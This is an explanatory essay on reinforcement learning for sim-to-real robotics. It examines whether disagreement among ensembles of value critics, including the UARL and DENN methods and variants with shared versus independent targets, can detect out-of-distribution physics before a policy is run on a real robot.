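# Whether disagreement among critics can reveal out-of-distribution states before a policy is run in the target domain

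## The deployment problem and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn high rewards. Because this is hard on machines, roboticists usually train the controller in a simulator and then copy it onto the real robot. The real robot may differ from the simulated one, and the obvious way to find out whether the difference matters is to switch the robot on and watch. One proposal for finding out earlier is to train several predictors of future reward, apply them to data already recorded on the real robot, and treat disagreement among them as a warning.

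A four-legged robot might be trained in simulation with a 50 kg body, while the real robot weighs 55 kg because it carries a battery and a sensor mast missing from the model. On the first run, the controller commands the torques that moved the lighter body, so the legs push off too weakly, the trunk sags and a foot lands early. The robot is now in a posture that was rare in training, and the controller's next command fits it even less well. *Physical AI* (2026) lists overshoot, sluggish tracking and unexpected slip as the typical symptoms of wrong simulated physics. It adds that the closed loop, in which every action shapes the next observation, amplifies any mismatch between simulated and real physics.

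A fall is only one possible outcome. In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) worked with a real four-legged robot, ANYmal-D, and they warn that real loads can cause excess motor current, overheating and an unstable gait even when the simulated walk looks steady. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that a controller can also score very well in simulation by exploiting errors in the simulated physics. They warn that moving such a controller to hardware can endanger the robot, its surroundings and people nearby.

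### States, critics and disagreement

A *state* s describes the situation at one instant, which here means the joint angles and speeds and the tilt and velocity of the trunk. An *action* a is the command sent to the motors, and a *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state. After each action, the environment returns a *reward* r, such as 1 for a step at the requested speed and 0 for a stumble, and moves to a next state s'. Together, (s, a, r, s') is called a *transition*. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and action. Five extra kilograms change the dynamics but not the policy.

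The *discount* γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less than immediate ones.

A *critic* is a learned function Q(s,a) that predicts the total discounted reward if the robot takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. The true total isn't given during training, so the critic is trained to make its predictions consistent with each other. Q(s,a) should equal the reward r just received plus the discounted value of the next state s' and the policy's action a' in that state. This sum, r + γQ(s',a'), is the *Bellman target*. Training adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between Q(s,a) and the target.

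Suppose γ is 0.9, the robot earns a reward of 1, and the critic rates the next state and action at 8. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. If the critic had predicted 9, training pulls its prediction down towards 8.2. If the robot takes the same action in the same state with its heavier body, it still earns 1 but ends up in a half-stumble with a value of only 2, so the target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. The correct value is lower even though s and a are the same, and a critic that trained only on the light body still predicts 8.2.

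One critic gives no hint that anything is wrong. So an engineer might train N of them for the same policy, each starting from different random weights. Where the training data are dense, the targets pin all the critics to nearly the same answer. Where the data are thin, many different functions fit equally well, and the random start has a large say in which of them a given critic settles on. (Draw several smooth curves through the same dozen points: they nearly coincide among the points and wander apart beyond them.) The usual measure of the spread is the variance of the predictions,

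σ²(s,a) = (1/N) Σᵢ (Qᵢ(s,a) − Q̄(s,a))²,

where Q̄(s,a) is the average of the N predictions. Three critics that predict 8.1, 8.2 and 8.3 have a variance of about 0.007. Three that predict 4, 8 and 12 have a variance of about 10.7. Neither number means much alone, because doubling every reward doubles every prediction and quadruples the variance. A cut-off between "agree" and "disagree" therefore has to come from comparison with the variance on familiar data.

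Critics may differ where data are thin, but nothing in the formula forces them to. Three critics can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Disagreement among critics is also easy to confuse with randomness in the outcome. Suppose a robot steps onto loose gravel. Half the time the foot holds and the rest of the walk is worth 10, and half the time it slips and the rest is worth 2, so the correct prediction is 6. Critics trained on plenty of gravel will all predict about 6, with almost no variance, even though the result of the next step is unpredictable. This *aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, and more data will not remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of data and shrinks as data come in, and this is the kind that an ensemble of critics may be able to detect. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) apply the same variance idea to predictions of the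 next state in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a test suite for detectors of abnormal conditions. They advise treating disagreement as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, not as a complete anomaly score. The same advice applies to critics, because low variance at the edge of the gravel means that they have learned the average outcome, and the robot may still fall over.

### Why the usual remedies end on the real robot

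The most popular way to cope with a wrong simulator is *domain randomization*. At the start of each training episode, the simulator draws a new body mass, floor friction and other physical properties, and the policy has to work with all of them. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) describes this as modelling the discrepancy between the source domain (where the policy trains) and the target domain (where people will use it) as variability inside the source. If the real mass lies within the simulated range, the policy has already trained on something like it. The critic learns roughly an average of the values across the simulated variants.

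The result then depends on the range. A range of 45 to 52 kg excludes the 55 kg robot, and a range of 30 to 100 kg may produce an overly cautious gait that suits no particular body. Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020) observe in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* that the method is sensitive to which parameters the designer randomizes and to the distributions the designer draws them from. The review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) reports that policies trained with fixed ranges have transferred to real robots in several cases without any real data, but that they usually perform worse in the target domain than policies trained with methods that adapt the range.

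People mostly learn whether the randomization range was wide enough by running the policy. In the general recipe that Aljalbout and colleagues give for moving from simulation to reality, the fifth step is to evaluate the policy in the real environment, and the sixth is to adjust the simulator to match the real performance and train again. Danesh and colleagues object that domain randomization assumes somebody can safely validate the policy in the target domain.

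*Off-dynamics reinforcement learning* goes at the mismatch more directly, by adapting the policy to dynamics other than those of its simulator. Eysenbach and colleagues illustrate the need with a driver whose aggressive style works on a dry racetrack and fails catastrophically on an icy road. Their algorithm keeps most of the training in the source domain and adds a correction to the reward:

Δr = log p_target(s'|s,a) − log p_source(s'|s,a).

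A transition that is equally likely in both domains gets no correction. One with probability 0.8 in the simulator and 0.1 in reality gets a correction of log(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1, so the policy learns to avoid manoeuvres that only the simulator permits. Two classifiers estimate this correction by learning to tell target transitions from source transitions. The algorithm collects the target transitions they need by periodically running the half-trained policy in the target domain, which for the racer means driving on the ice.

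Methods differ in how much interaction with the target domain they need. *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation via Value-Guided Data Filtering* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies a setting with, for example, one target interaction for every ten from the source. It also describes methods that use a dataset already recorded in the target domain, whose success depends on the quality of that dataset. So Danesh and colleagues overstate a little when they write that domain randomization and off-dynamics learning both work by direct interaction with the target. Randomized training can also finish before the policy runs on the real robot, which then happens when somebody checks the result. This makes little difference for safety, because either way the new policy acts in the target domain before anyone has good grounds to trust it there.

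Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017) had already complained in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* that research on transfer concentrated on saving samples and ignored what might happen when a policy first runs in a new environment, before any adaptation. They proposed capping the motor torque. If the worst damage from violating a safety constraint is proportional to the torque limit, then expected damage is at most p times that limit, in suitable units, where p is the probability that the robot violates a constraint. To keep this product under a fixed budget, the operator starts with a cap low enough for even p = 1, then raises it as runs show violations to be rare.

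This scheme is sensible for a robot arm, its intended use. It is less suitable for a walking robot, which needs considerable torque just to stand up. It also still requires running the policy to learn how the policy behaves.

The engineer would therefore like to test a policy before running it on the real robot. They have the simulator, the candidate policy, its critics, and perhaps a recording of the real robot under an older, trusted controller. Uncertainty-Aware RL (UARL), the method of Danesh and colleagues, computes critic variance on such a recording and withholds the candidate policy while the variance exceeds a threshold. This test requires running only the older controller on the real robot.

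### Three questions in one word

The test is usually said to detect "out-of-distribution" conditions. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) defines a problem as in-distribution when the process that generates the test data is indistinguishable from the one that generated the training data, and as out-of-distribution otherwise. This definition is clear enough for a translation program that trains on one body of documents and meets another. But a robot has states, physics and a task, any of which can differ from training while the others stay the same, so the term covers at least three questions.

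Whether a state is unfamiliar depends on the coverage of the training runs. A robot lying on its side may be in a state that no training run reached, even though gravity, mass and friction are exactly as simulated. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) describes such a case, in which an agent is displaced into unfamiliar territory but each individual transition remains perfectly predictable.

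**Have the dynamics changed?** Each state may look ordinary even if they have. The heavy robot can stand in a posture that the simulator produced thousands of times, and the difference appears only once it acts. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) separates sensory shifts, such as nightfall for an agent trained by day, from semantic shifts, such as a change in tyre friction, which alter how the environment behaves. A detector built to find unfamiliar states can miss changed dynamics, and the reverse is also true. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) notes that methods for detecting altered transitions fail to identify unfamiliar states.

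**Will the policy fail?** The robot's owner needs to know this, and neither of the other answers settles it. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, the difference in the reward a given policy earns in each. They stress that an exact copy of real physics is neither achievable nor necessary, because a robust policy can perform well despite the difference. Xu and colleagues explain one way this happens. An action may lead to different next states in the two domains, but if the expected future reward from both states is about the same, the change has almost no effect on performance. Arjovsky makes a similar point about ordinary prediction. If the new data contain familiar inputs in different proportions, a predictor that is accurate on all of them stays accurate, even where a detector could easily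 distinguish the two datasets.

A policy can also fail without encountering anything new. *Physical AI* gives the example of a simulated insertion task that counts a part as seated once it reaches the right depth, even though the part would not hold in a real fixture. This failure involves neither unfamiliar states nor altered physics, so a detector of either would miss it.

The UARL proposal involves all three questions. Danesh and colleagues define a whole environment as out-of-distribution if its physical parameters lie outside the set covered in training. They measure critic variance at individual states and actions, then use the result to decide whether to deploy the policy, a decision that relies on predicting its performance. Each of these steps needs its own justification.

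Danesh and colleagues hold that disagreement among critics can reveal out-of-distribution states before deployment, provided that training deliberately drives the critics away from their targets on data from altered simulations. Sceptics about ordinary ensembles reply that critics with the same data and similar architectures can all be wrong together, so their agreement is weak evidence of safety. Mittag and colleagues, among others, prefer to check transitions by comparing the state that followed an action with the one that a model of the training dynamics predicts.

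## The case for critics trained to disagree outside their data

UARL tries to fix a weakness that ensembles also have in ordinary prediction. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), a review of ways to estimate uncertainty, discusses ensembles whose members differ only in their random starting weights. It lists them among the most widely used practical methods, partly because they perform well, but warns that they can underestimate uncertainty if their members learn similar functions. One remedy is to add a term to the training loss that encourages the members to differ.

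Wabartha, Durand and colleagues (2020) developed a version of this remedy, called DENN, in *Handling Black Swan Events in Deep Learning with Diversely Extrapolated Neural Networks*. Two of them, Maxime Wabartha and Joelle Pineau, later worked on UARL, whose central formula adapts the DENN loss.

### How DENN pushes networks away from a reference

DENN begins with one network, g, which trains on the data in the usual way and then stays fixed as a reference. Each member f of the ensemble then trains to minimize

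mean over the data of (f(x) − y)² + λ × mean over the repulsive points of exp(−(f(x) − g(x))² / 2δ²),

where y is the correct answer for the input x. The first term is the ordinary squared error. The second applies at *repulsive points*, inputs at which the designer wants the networks to disagree. It equals 1 where f and g give the same answer and falls towards 0 as their answers separate, so training pushes f away from g. The weight λ sets how much this push counts against accuracy on the data, and δ sets how far apart two answers must be before the penalty fades.

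A model with spare capacity can fit the data and still differ from g elsewhere. Suppose the only data point is y = 2 at x = 1, and the model is a straight line, f(x) = a + bx. Every line with a + b = 2 fits perfectly. At x = 3 such a line predicts 2 + 2b, which can take any value because b is free. Wabartha and colleagues prove a general version for linear models with more parameters than data points. Given a single repulsive point, some model fits the data exactly and differs from g at that point by as much as the designer likes. They have no such proof for neural networks, but expect large networks to have similar spare capacity.

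The usefulness of the disagreement depends on where the repulsive points lie. Points drawn at random from the whole input space may be far from anything that could occur (most random arrangements of pixels look like static), and disagreement about them is of little use. Wabartha and colleagues therefore prefer points at the edge of the training data. They either add noise to the training inputs, so that some of the copies land just outside the data, or borrow inputs from a similar dataset. They expect the disagreement forced there to spread outwards into regions for which they have no examples. Some noisy copies land inside the data instead, where the two terms oppose each other and mildly smooth the predictions.

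DENN trains each member to avoid g, but not to avoid the other members. Wabartha and colleagues, who invented DENN, point out that when the output is a single number, networks with the same δ can all move far from g and end up close to each other. They avoided this by drawing a separate δ for each network from a range of 0.001 to about 0.32.

The first test of the method used ten data points from a curve with two humps, the second of which lay outside the data. The predictions of fifty DENN networks spread widely enough to cover the unseen hump, but those of several rival ensemble methods did not. In a second experiment, the networks learned to recognize handwritten digits, with pictures of clothing as the repulsive points, and then had to classify letters, which none of them had seen. Each network was almost certain of its answer, with an average entropy of 0.04, where 0 is complete certainty.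 The entropy of their combined prediction was 1.56, so the networks were mostly confident in different answers. On real digits the ensemble was 98.7% accurate, against 98.6% for an ordinary ensemble, so the extra disagreement did not reduce accuracy on familiar inputs.

The third experiment is the closest to robotics. A simulated arm learned to reach for a red ball from camera images by imitating recorded demonstrations. The repulsive images showed a green ball, and the test images a blue one. An ordinary ensemble of ten networks was more confident about the blue ball than about the red one it had trained on, so its confidence was misleading as a warning signal. DENN was more confident about the red ball. It also did better than the ordinary ensemble when a rectangle replaced the ball, although no repulsive image had shown a change of shape.

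This last result matters most for UARL, because nobody can build repulsive data for every way in which a real robot may differ from its simulator. For UARL to work, forcing disagreement over one kind of change must also raise disagreement over others. The experiment shows that this can happen, at least for colour and shape in simple images. However, raising λ from 1 to 10 also increased uncertainty about the familiar red ball. The method also needs three datasets: one for training, one for repulsion and one for choosing λ and δ (here, images of a yellow ball). Wabartha and colleagues left the extension to reinforcement learning as future work.

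### From correct answers to Bellman targets

DENN needs a correct answer y for every training input. A critic has no such answer, because its Bellman target depends partly on its own prediction for the next state. Danesh and colleagues drop the reference network g and use the Bellman target both as the value to match on familiar data and as the value to avoid on altered data.

*Nominal* data are recordings from the simulator in its ordinary condition. *Repulsive* data come from the same simulator with a physical parameter, such as mass or friction, changed. The same behaviour policy initially collects both sets, so they differ in physics but not in policy. In one experiment with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the friction coefficient was 0.5 for the nominal data, 0.6 for the repulsive data and 0.8 in the target domain. The nominal and repulsive sets had 999 episodes each. The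 repulsive data therefore only had to lie slightly outside the nominal conditions and did not have to match the target.

Each critic Qᵢ trains to minimize

mean over nominal data of (Qᵢ(s,a) − yᵢ)² + λ × mean over repulsive data of exp(−(Qᵢ(s,a) − yᵢ)² / 2δ²),

where yᵢ = r + γQᵢ(s',a') is that critic's own target. The first half is ordinary critic training. The second is the *diversity term*.

If a transition with a target of 8.2 belongs to the nominal data, a critic that predicts 8.2 has no error to correct. If the transition belongs to the repulsive data, the same prediction incurs the maximum penalty of 1. Danesh and colleagues set δ to 0.01, so a prediction of 8.21 reduces the penalty to exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. At 8.22 the penalty is about 0.14, and at 8.23 about 0.01. The penalty therefore nearly disappears once the prediction is a few hundredths from the target. Because the prediction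 can move in either direction, the formula alone does not determine how far apart two critics end up.

All the critics must match their targets on nominal data, which makes them agree. Each critic must miss its target on repulsive data, and since the critics started from different random weights, they should miss in different ways. Danesh and colleagues therefore expect low variance in familiar physics and high variance in altered physics, with the boundary roughly where the designer placed it.

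They adjust λ during training to keep the diversity term at about 10% of the total loss. If the nominal error averages 9 and the exponential averages 0.5, then λ = 2 makes the diversity term 1 out of a total of 10. If the nominal error falls to 0.9 and the exponential still averages 0.5, λ must fall to 0.2 to keep the same share. With λ = 0, the method is ordinary critic training.

Danesh and colleagues took δ = 0.01 from DENN's range but gave it to every critic. DENN had drawn a different δ for each network to keep the members from ending up alike. The sensitivity tests for the new method covered 450 training runs, with five shares for the diversity term between 1% and 20% and three values of δ. Shares of 15% or 20% combined with δ = 0.1 tended to do the most harm. These runs measured the policy's reward, so they support the default settings as safe for learning but do not show which settings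 best detect altered physics.

*Diverse Randomized Value Functions* (2024) describes a training term that pushes critics apart more directly than UARL does. The term maximizes the standard deviation of their predictions for actions that the recorded data do not support, in order to get reliable uncertainty estimates from a smaller ensemble. UARL instead pushes each critic away from its own target, and it does this for unfamiliar physics rather than unfamiliar actions.

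### Two critics and an existing algorithm

UARL changes only the critics' loss, so engineers can add it to existing algorithms. Danesh and colleagues chose three *offline* reinforcement learning algorithms, which train on recorded data without further trials. AWAC trains the policy to imitate recorded actions that the critics rate as better than usual. CQL trains critics to estimate values conservatively, so the policy is less likely to choose actions with inflated values. TD3BC combines a standard actor-critic algorithm with direct imitation of the recorded behaviour.

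All three come with two critics, and UARL keeps that number by default. EDAC, which also trains its critics to be diverse, uses ten. On one graphics card, adding UARL to CQL raised training time from 0.5 to 0.55 seconds per iteration and memory use from about 2 GB to about 4 GB.

Across five simulated bodies and three physical parameters, Danesh and colleagues found no case in which adding UARL during initial training lowered the policy's performance, and some in which it helped. Harm was possible because the policy learns from the critics, and the diversity term deliberately makes them wrong about some transitions. One plausible reason the policy did not get worse is that this term is a small share of the loss and applies only to the altered data, while the ordinary error still governs the nominal data.

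### Widening the simulator until the critics agree

UARL pairs the critics with a loop that determines how much physical variation the policy needs before anyone deploys it. The engineer starts with a behaviour policy, a simulator, a threshold τ for the variance, and a *target log*, which is a recording made in the target domain by a behaviour policy. The loop then runs as follows.

1. Record the behaviour policy in the unaltered simulator, which gives dataset D₀. Widen the range of one physical parameter slightly and record it again, which gives D₁.
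2. Train the policy and its critics with D₀ as nominal data and D₁ as repulsive data.
3. Compute the variance of the critics on the target log. If it is below τ, deploy the policy.
4. Otherwise, widen the range of the same parameter again and record the current policy there, which gives D₂. Move D₁ into the nominal data, use D₂ as the new repulsive data, fine-tune the policy and critics, and go back to step 3.

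The loop works because of the move in step 4. The critics train to miss their targets on D₁ in the first round and to match them in the second. The region of agreement therefore grows one ring at a time, always surrounded by a new ring where the critics are trained to disagree. If the real robot's physics lie outside the region of agreement, the critics should show high variance on the target log. Once the region has grown to include those physics, the variance should fall, and training can stop.

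The designer chooses the size of each ring. For Ant, a stable four-legged body, Danesh and colleagues multiplied the mass by 5, then 10, then 15. For Walker2d, which has two legs and falls over easily, the factors were 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. They raised friction in similar hand-picked steps and multiplied the noise in the starting position by 100 each time. The loop always varies a single parameter, which they list as a limitation. If the designer varies mass but the problem is a slippery floor, the variance may stay high however wide the range of masses becomes.

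In that case UARL never deploys the policy. Danesh and colleagues advise stopping training and reconsidering either the randomization or the target log, because they attribute the failure to these rather than to UARL. This is the safer way to fail, since the robot stays switched off, but an engineer still has to find out which of the two was wrong.

Fine-tuning on several datasets at once can also let new data overwrite what the policy learned from the old, or let the old data outweigh the new. UARL addresses this with a *balanced replay buffer*. A replay buffer stores past transitions, which the algorithm samples for training, and UARL bases the chance of drawing each one on the variance σ² of the critics' predictions. It weights nominal transitions by σ², so one with a variance of 16 is drawn four times as often as one with a variance of 4. It weights repulsive transitions by 1/σ², so those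 with lower variance are drawn more often.

Danesh and colleagues describe the buffer as favouring high-uncertainty states from the varied simulations, but this matches only half of the formula, which favours low-uncertainty states for repulsive data. The algorithm fills the buffer with datasets it already counts as nominal, so the rule favouring high uncertainty is probably the one that matters in practice. The balancing seems to help. Without it, the policies for Ant and HalfCheetah learned more slowly, got less reward and lost more of their earlier skill.

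### The deployment gate, worked by hand

With two critics, the average of the predictions Q₁ and Q₂ lies halfway between them, so each prediction differs from the average by half the gap, and the variance is (Q₁ − Q₂)²/4.

Suppose a target log contains three state-action pairs and τ is 25. The numbers are invented, and a real log contains thousands of entries. The table shows the predictions before and after one round of widening and retraining.

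| Logged pair | Critics before | Variance before | Critics after | Variance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210, 206 | 4 | 205, 201 | 4 |
| 2 | 198, 190 | 16 | 191, 185 | 9 |
| 3 | 240, 180 | 900 | 188, 180 | 16 |
| Mean | | about 307 | | about 9.7 |

Before retraining, the mean variance is (4 + 16 + 900)/3, or about 307. This is far above the threshold of 25, so the gate blocks deployment. The first two pairs would have passed on their own, but the third raises the mean above the threshold. It may record the moment when a heavy body sagged after a step. The critics had no training data like it, and one predicts a third more future reward than the other.

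The engineer then widens the range of simulated masses and retrains. The nominal data now includes sagging steps, so both critics are trained to match their targets on them, and their predictions for the third pair move closer together, to 188 and 180. The mean variance drops to about 9.7, and the policy passes. The calculation uses the same log as before, with only the critics changed, and nobody has run the new policy on the robot.

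(UARL also recomputes τ after each round, from the variance on conditions that have become familiar. The example keeps it at 25 for simplicity.)

In a long log, averaging can hide a large variance on a single pair. Out of 100 pairs, 99 might have a variance of 4 and one a variance of 900. The mean is then (99 × 4 + 900)/100, or about 13, and the policy passes even though the critics are 60 apart on one of the recorded states. If that state comes just before a fall, the average hides the only useful warning. An engineer could guard against this by checking the largest values as well as the mean. Danesh and colleagues did something similar on their real robot. They plotted the variance over time and approved the policy once all the traces from the log lay below the threshold.

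### Why this should beat plain randomization

Plain domain randomization has no built-in criterion for how much to randomize. Danesh and colleagues criticize the lack of clear guidance on how to design the randomization, so practitioners have to guess the range.

The loop replaces this guess with a measurement. It starts with a narrow range and widens it until the critics agree on the target log, so the policy trains on as little irrelevant variation as possible. Danesh and colleagues stopped at −3 to 3 kg for their robot's added body mass, instead of the simulator's default of −5 to 5 kg. They argue that the narrower range speeds up training and avoids an overly cautious policy.

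Danesh and colleagues also tested whether gradual widening saves data. They trained UARL through its sequence of ranges and the ordinary algorithms on the final range from the start, counting both the nominal and the repulsive samples that UARL used. They report that UARL needed fewer samples in 84% of 45 combinations of body, parameter and algorithm, although the difference was statistically significant in only 35%. The 84% looks too high, because their own table shows UARL needing more samples in at least ten of the 45 cases, which would leave at most 78% in which it needed fewer. In the worst case, CQL on the swimming body with varied mass, UARL needed about 8.6 million more. Gradual widening probably does save data on average, but an engineer couldn't rely on it to do so for a particular robot.

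Like UARL, offline domain randomization can choose a range from recorded data, but it can fit the simulator to that data without critics. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) mentions a proof from the same year that this method is statistically consistent. UARL adds a decision about whether to deploy a particular policy or hold it back.

Danesh and colleagues emphasize this ability to block deployment most. In *SPiDR*, As, Qu and colleagues (2025) likewise consider domain randomization more practical than provably safe methods but prone to unsafe behaviour. Danesh and colleagues give three examples of how a walking robot can fail. If the simulated masses are all higher than the real one, the policy may learn to hold the body too high, and the robot tips over. If they are all too low, the robot may crouch, strike its feet on the ground and wear out its joints. If the simulated floor has too much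 grip, the policy learns to rely on traction that the real floor lacks, and the robot slips and falls.

A policy can have any of these faults without scoring lower in simulation, so a designer who looks only at the score has no reason to hesitate. The critics' variance on a recording from the real robot is a second number the designer can check, and it depends on the real physics because the recorded states do.

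All of this requires the variance to rise when the physics are wrong. Danesh and colleagues support that claim with several mathematical propositions and with experiments. In the experiments, critics without the diversity term often failed to separate familiar conditions from altered ones. By their account, an engineer who applied the same gate to ordinary critics, without the repulsive data, would have little protection.

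## The case against relying on ordinary critic ensembles

The members of an ordinary critic ensemble share an architecture, a dataset and a training method, so any disagreement among them comes only from their random starting weights. They may therefore all extrapolate in the same way, even in unfamiliar conditions.

Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, give an exact result for critics with infinitely wide layers, an idealization that makes training simple enough to solve. Across random initializations, the trained critics' predictions for a given state and action follow a bell curve. Its centre depends on the architecture, the recorded transitions and their rewards, while its width depends only on the architecture and the transitions. The critics all scatter around the same centre, and how widely they scatter doesn't show whether that centre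 is right.

The average squared error of the critics splits into two parts:

average of (Qᵢ − true value)² = (Q̄ − true value)² + σ².

In the robot example, extra weight lowered the correct value of an action from 8.2 to 2.8. If three critics still predict 8.1, 8.2 and 8.3, the squared error of their mean prediction is 5.4², or about 29, while their variance, which is the only one of the two that a deployment gate uses, is about 0.007.

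A small ensemble adds sampling noise. Under the same idealization, Zanger and colleagues show that the variance measured from N critics scatters around its true value according to a chi-squared distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom. For two critics, this means that the measured variance falls below a tenth of the true one about a quarter of the time. For ten critics, it happens less than once in 2,000 cases. UARL uses two by default. It averages over a long log, but the same two critics score every entry, so a chance agreement at one state may well extend to similar ones. (The theorem covers ordinary critics, and UARL's diversity term changes how the critics train.)

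### Independent and shared targets

Critics can also stop disagreeing because they share a Bellman target. With *independent targets*, each critic learns from its own prediction for the next state, whereas with a *shared target*, all of them learn from a single number, usually a pessimistic one such as the lowest of their predictions. The pessimism is useful because critics tend to overestimate the value of some actions, and the policy then seeks out those actions.

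Suppose two critics value the next state at 10 and 14, the reward is 1 and γ is 0.9.

| | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for the next state | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| Independent targets | 10 | 13.6 | 3.6 |
| Shared minimum target | 10 | 10 | 0 |

With independent targets, the critics' disagreement about the next state carries back to the current one. The gap is multiplied by 0.9 with each step back, so it is still about 1.4 ten steps before the uncertain state. With a shared target computed from the minimum of their estimates, two critics that fit the target perfectly agree completely. Their disagreement about the next state only lowers the target, which is 10 instead of the 11.8 that their average would give. A policy trained on the lower value becomes more cautious, but a gate that checks the spread between the critics gives no warning because there is no spread left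 to detect.

UARL's formula gives each critic its own target, so in principle it keeps the 3.6. But engineers add UARL to existing algorithms, including TD3BC, which builds on TD3. As Soffair and Katz (2026) explain in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, TD3 takes the minimum of its two critics. An implementation that kept this minimum would get nearly all of its disagreement from the diversity term.

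In the main work on this problem, *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) found that most ensemble methods, offline and online, used shared pessimistic targets. They showed that subtracting the critics' standard deviation from their average, which should give a cautious estimate, can give an optimistic one when the critics share a target.

Their proof also assumes infinitely wide networks. Let e stand for the part of each critic's prediction that comes from its random start, with one entry for every recorded transition. Let C be a matrix that measures how similar each transition's next state and action are to the states and actions in the data. The sum B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + … then carries each entry's effect back along the recorded paths. The amount subtracted from the average is

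- with independent targets: √(average of (Be)²),
- with shared targets: B × √(average of e²).

The independent version adds up the effects before squaring them, so its penalty is never negative. The shared version's penalty can be negative because it takes the standard deviations first and then multiplies them by B, which can contain negative numbers. Suppose two transitions have standard deviations of 1 and 3, and B gives them weights of 1 and −0.5. The shared penalty is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and subtracting it raises the estimate, so the method rewards uncertainty. If the two random parts are uncorrelated, the independent penalty is √(1 + 0.25 × 9), or about 1.8.

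Ghasemipour and colleagues checked whether this could happen outside the proof. They generated random datasets of five episodes with five steps each, trained linear critics on them and repeated the calculation 1,000 times. Excluding runs in which training would have diverged, 221 runs contained at least one state-action pair with a negative penalty.

The MSG algorithm uses fully separate critics with independent targets. In its tests, a simulated four-legged body had to cross mazes, with a reward only at the goal. On the two large mazes, MSG scored 72.6 and 71.4 with 64 critics, and 46.8 and 58.2 with four. IQL, the best earlier method, scored 39.6 and 47.5. Versions with shared targets failed completely on the harder mazes with either number of critics, although their code differed from MSG's by only two lines.

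On the easier, standard walking and running tasks, a shared minimum did as well as MSG with four critics. With 64 critics, the shared minimum's performance dropped significantly in 7 of 12 settings, while MSG's stayed the same.

These experiments measured reward, so they support using independent targets for learning, but only indirectly support using them to raise alarms. Ghasemipour and colleagues also concede that independence isn't always enough. If a dataset contains only expert behaviour, even separate critics have no examples of bad actions to learn from, and MSG then needs an extra term that lowers the values of actions outside the data. Recordings from a trusted controller on a real robot are likely to be narrow in the same way.

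### Disagreement as a brake on learning

Danesh and colleagues compare UARL with three earlier methods that create or use critic disagreement: EDAC, PBRL and RORL. All three train policies on recorded data, so a policy can't try an action to find out whether the critics overrate it. The methods are designed to keep the policy away from actions the critics may overrate.

EDAC extends SAC-N, which trains N critics toward a shared target based on their lowest prediction. *UNIQ* (2026) gives the expected minimum as the mean minus c(N) standard deviations, where c(N) grows slowly with N, from about 0.56 for two critics to 1.54 for ten. If the predictions have a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2, the lowest of two averages about 10.9 and the lowest of ten about 8.9. Adding critics therefore makes the value estimate more cautious, but only where their predictions differ.

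EDAC creates this spread by changing how the critics respond to small changes in an action. A critic's gradient with respect to the action is the direction in which its prediction rises fastest. EDAC trains the critics' gradients to point in different directions by minimizing the cosine similarity between them (1 for the same direction, −1 for opposite ones). Suppose two critics both value a recorded action at 8. If both predictions rise by 2 per unit of change, an action half a unit away gets 9 from each, so the minimum rises to 9 and the policy shifts toward that action. If one prediction rises and the other falls at that rate, the new action gets 9 and 7, so the minimum drops to 7 and the policy stays close to the recorded action.

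*UNIQ* credits this training term with making the standard deviation a more reliable signal of unfamiliar data, which is plausible for unfamiliar actions. But the term only separates the critics for actions near the recorded ones. It doesn't train them to disagree when a slippery floor changes the result of the same action.

PBRL (pessimistic bootstrapping) and RORL, which adds conservative smoothing, also penalize unfamiliar actions during training. Danesh and colleagues say these methods avoid unfamiliar conditions, while UARL tries to detect them explicitly. They still test all three avoidance methods as detectors, although none was designed for detection.

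The approach of using disagreement to lower the target remains popular because it helps policies learn. Soffair and Katz train every critic on

y = r + γ(Q_min − ασ),

where Q_min is the lowest prediction for the next state, σ is the standard deviation and α sets the strength of the penalty. For the critics that predicted 10 and 14, σ is 2. With a reward of 1 and α = 0.5, both critics train towards 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 1) = 9.1. On six simulated bodies, the best setting of α raised average reward by 18.5% for TD3 and 18.8% for another common algorithm, SAC. So the method measures disagreement, uses it well and then trains all the critics on the same number.

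Penalizing disagreement during training also complicates using it later as a test. The policy learns to choose actions on which its critics agree, so low disagreement among the same critics about those actions partly reflects the training. This problem affects UARL's gate less, because the gate scores actions that a different policy took in the target domain.

### Distance instead of disagreement

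Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2023) argue in *DARL* that the usual uncertainty estimates are too unreliable for learning from recorded data. In their simple test, an agent moves along a line, and its action is a number between −1.2 and 1.2 that sets how far it moves. The 20,000 recorded actions came from two policies, one moving right and the other left, each by about 1. The data form two narrow bands with an empty region between them, where a good detector should give high uncertainty.

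Zhang and colleagues first tested *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a single network, repeats the prediction and measures how much the answers vary. It gave nearly the same uncertainty everywhere, and they suspect this is because the training target keeps changing as the critic learns. An ensemble detected unfamiliar states but gave wrong answers about unfamiliar actions. A network trained to reproduce the data identified actions beyond the two bands of data as unfamiliar, but not those in the empty region between them.

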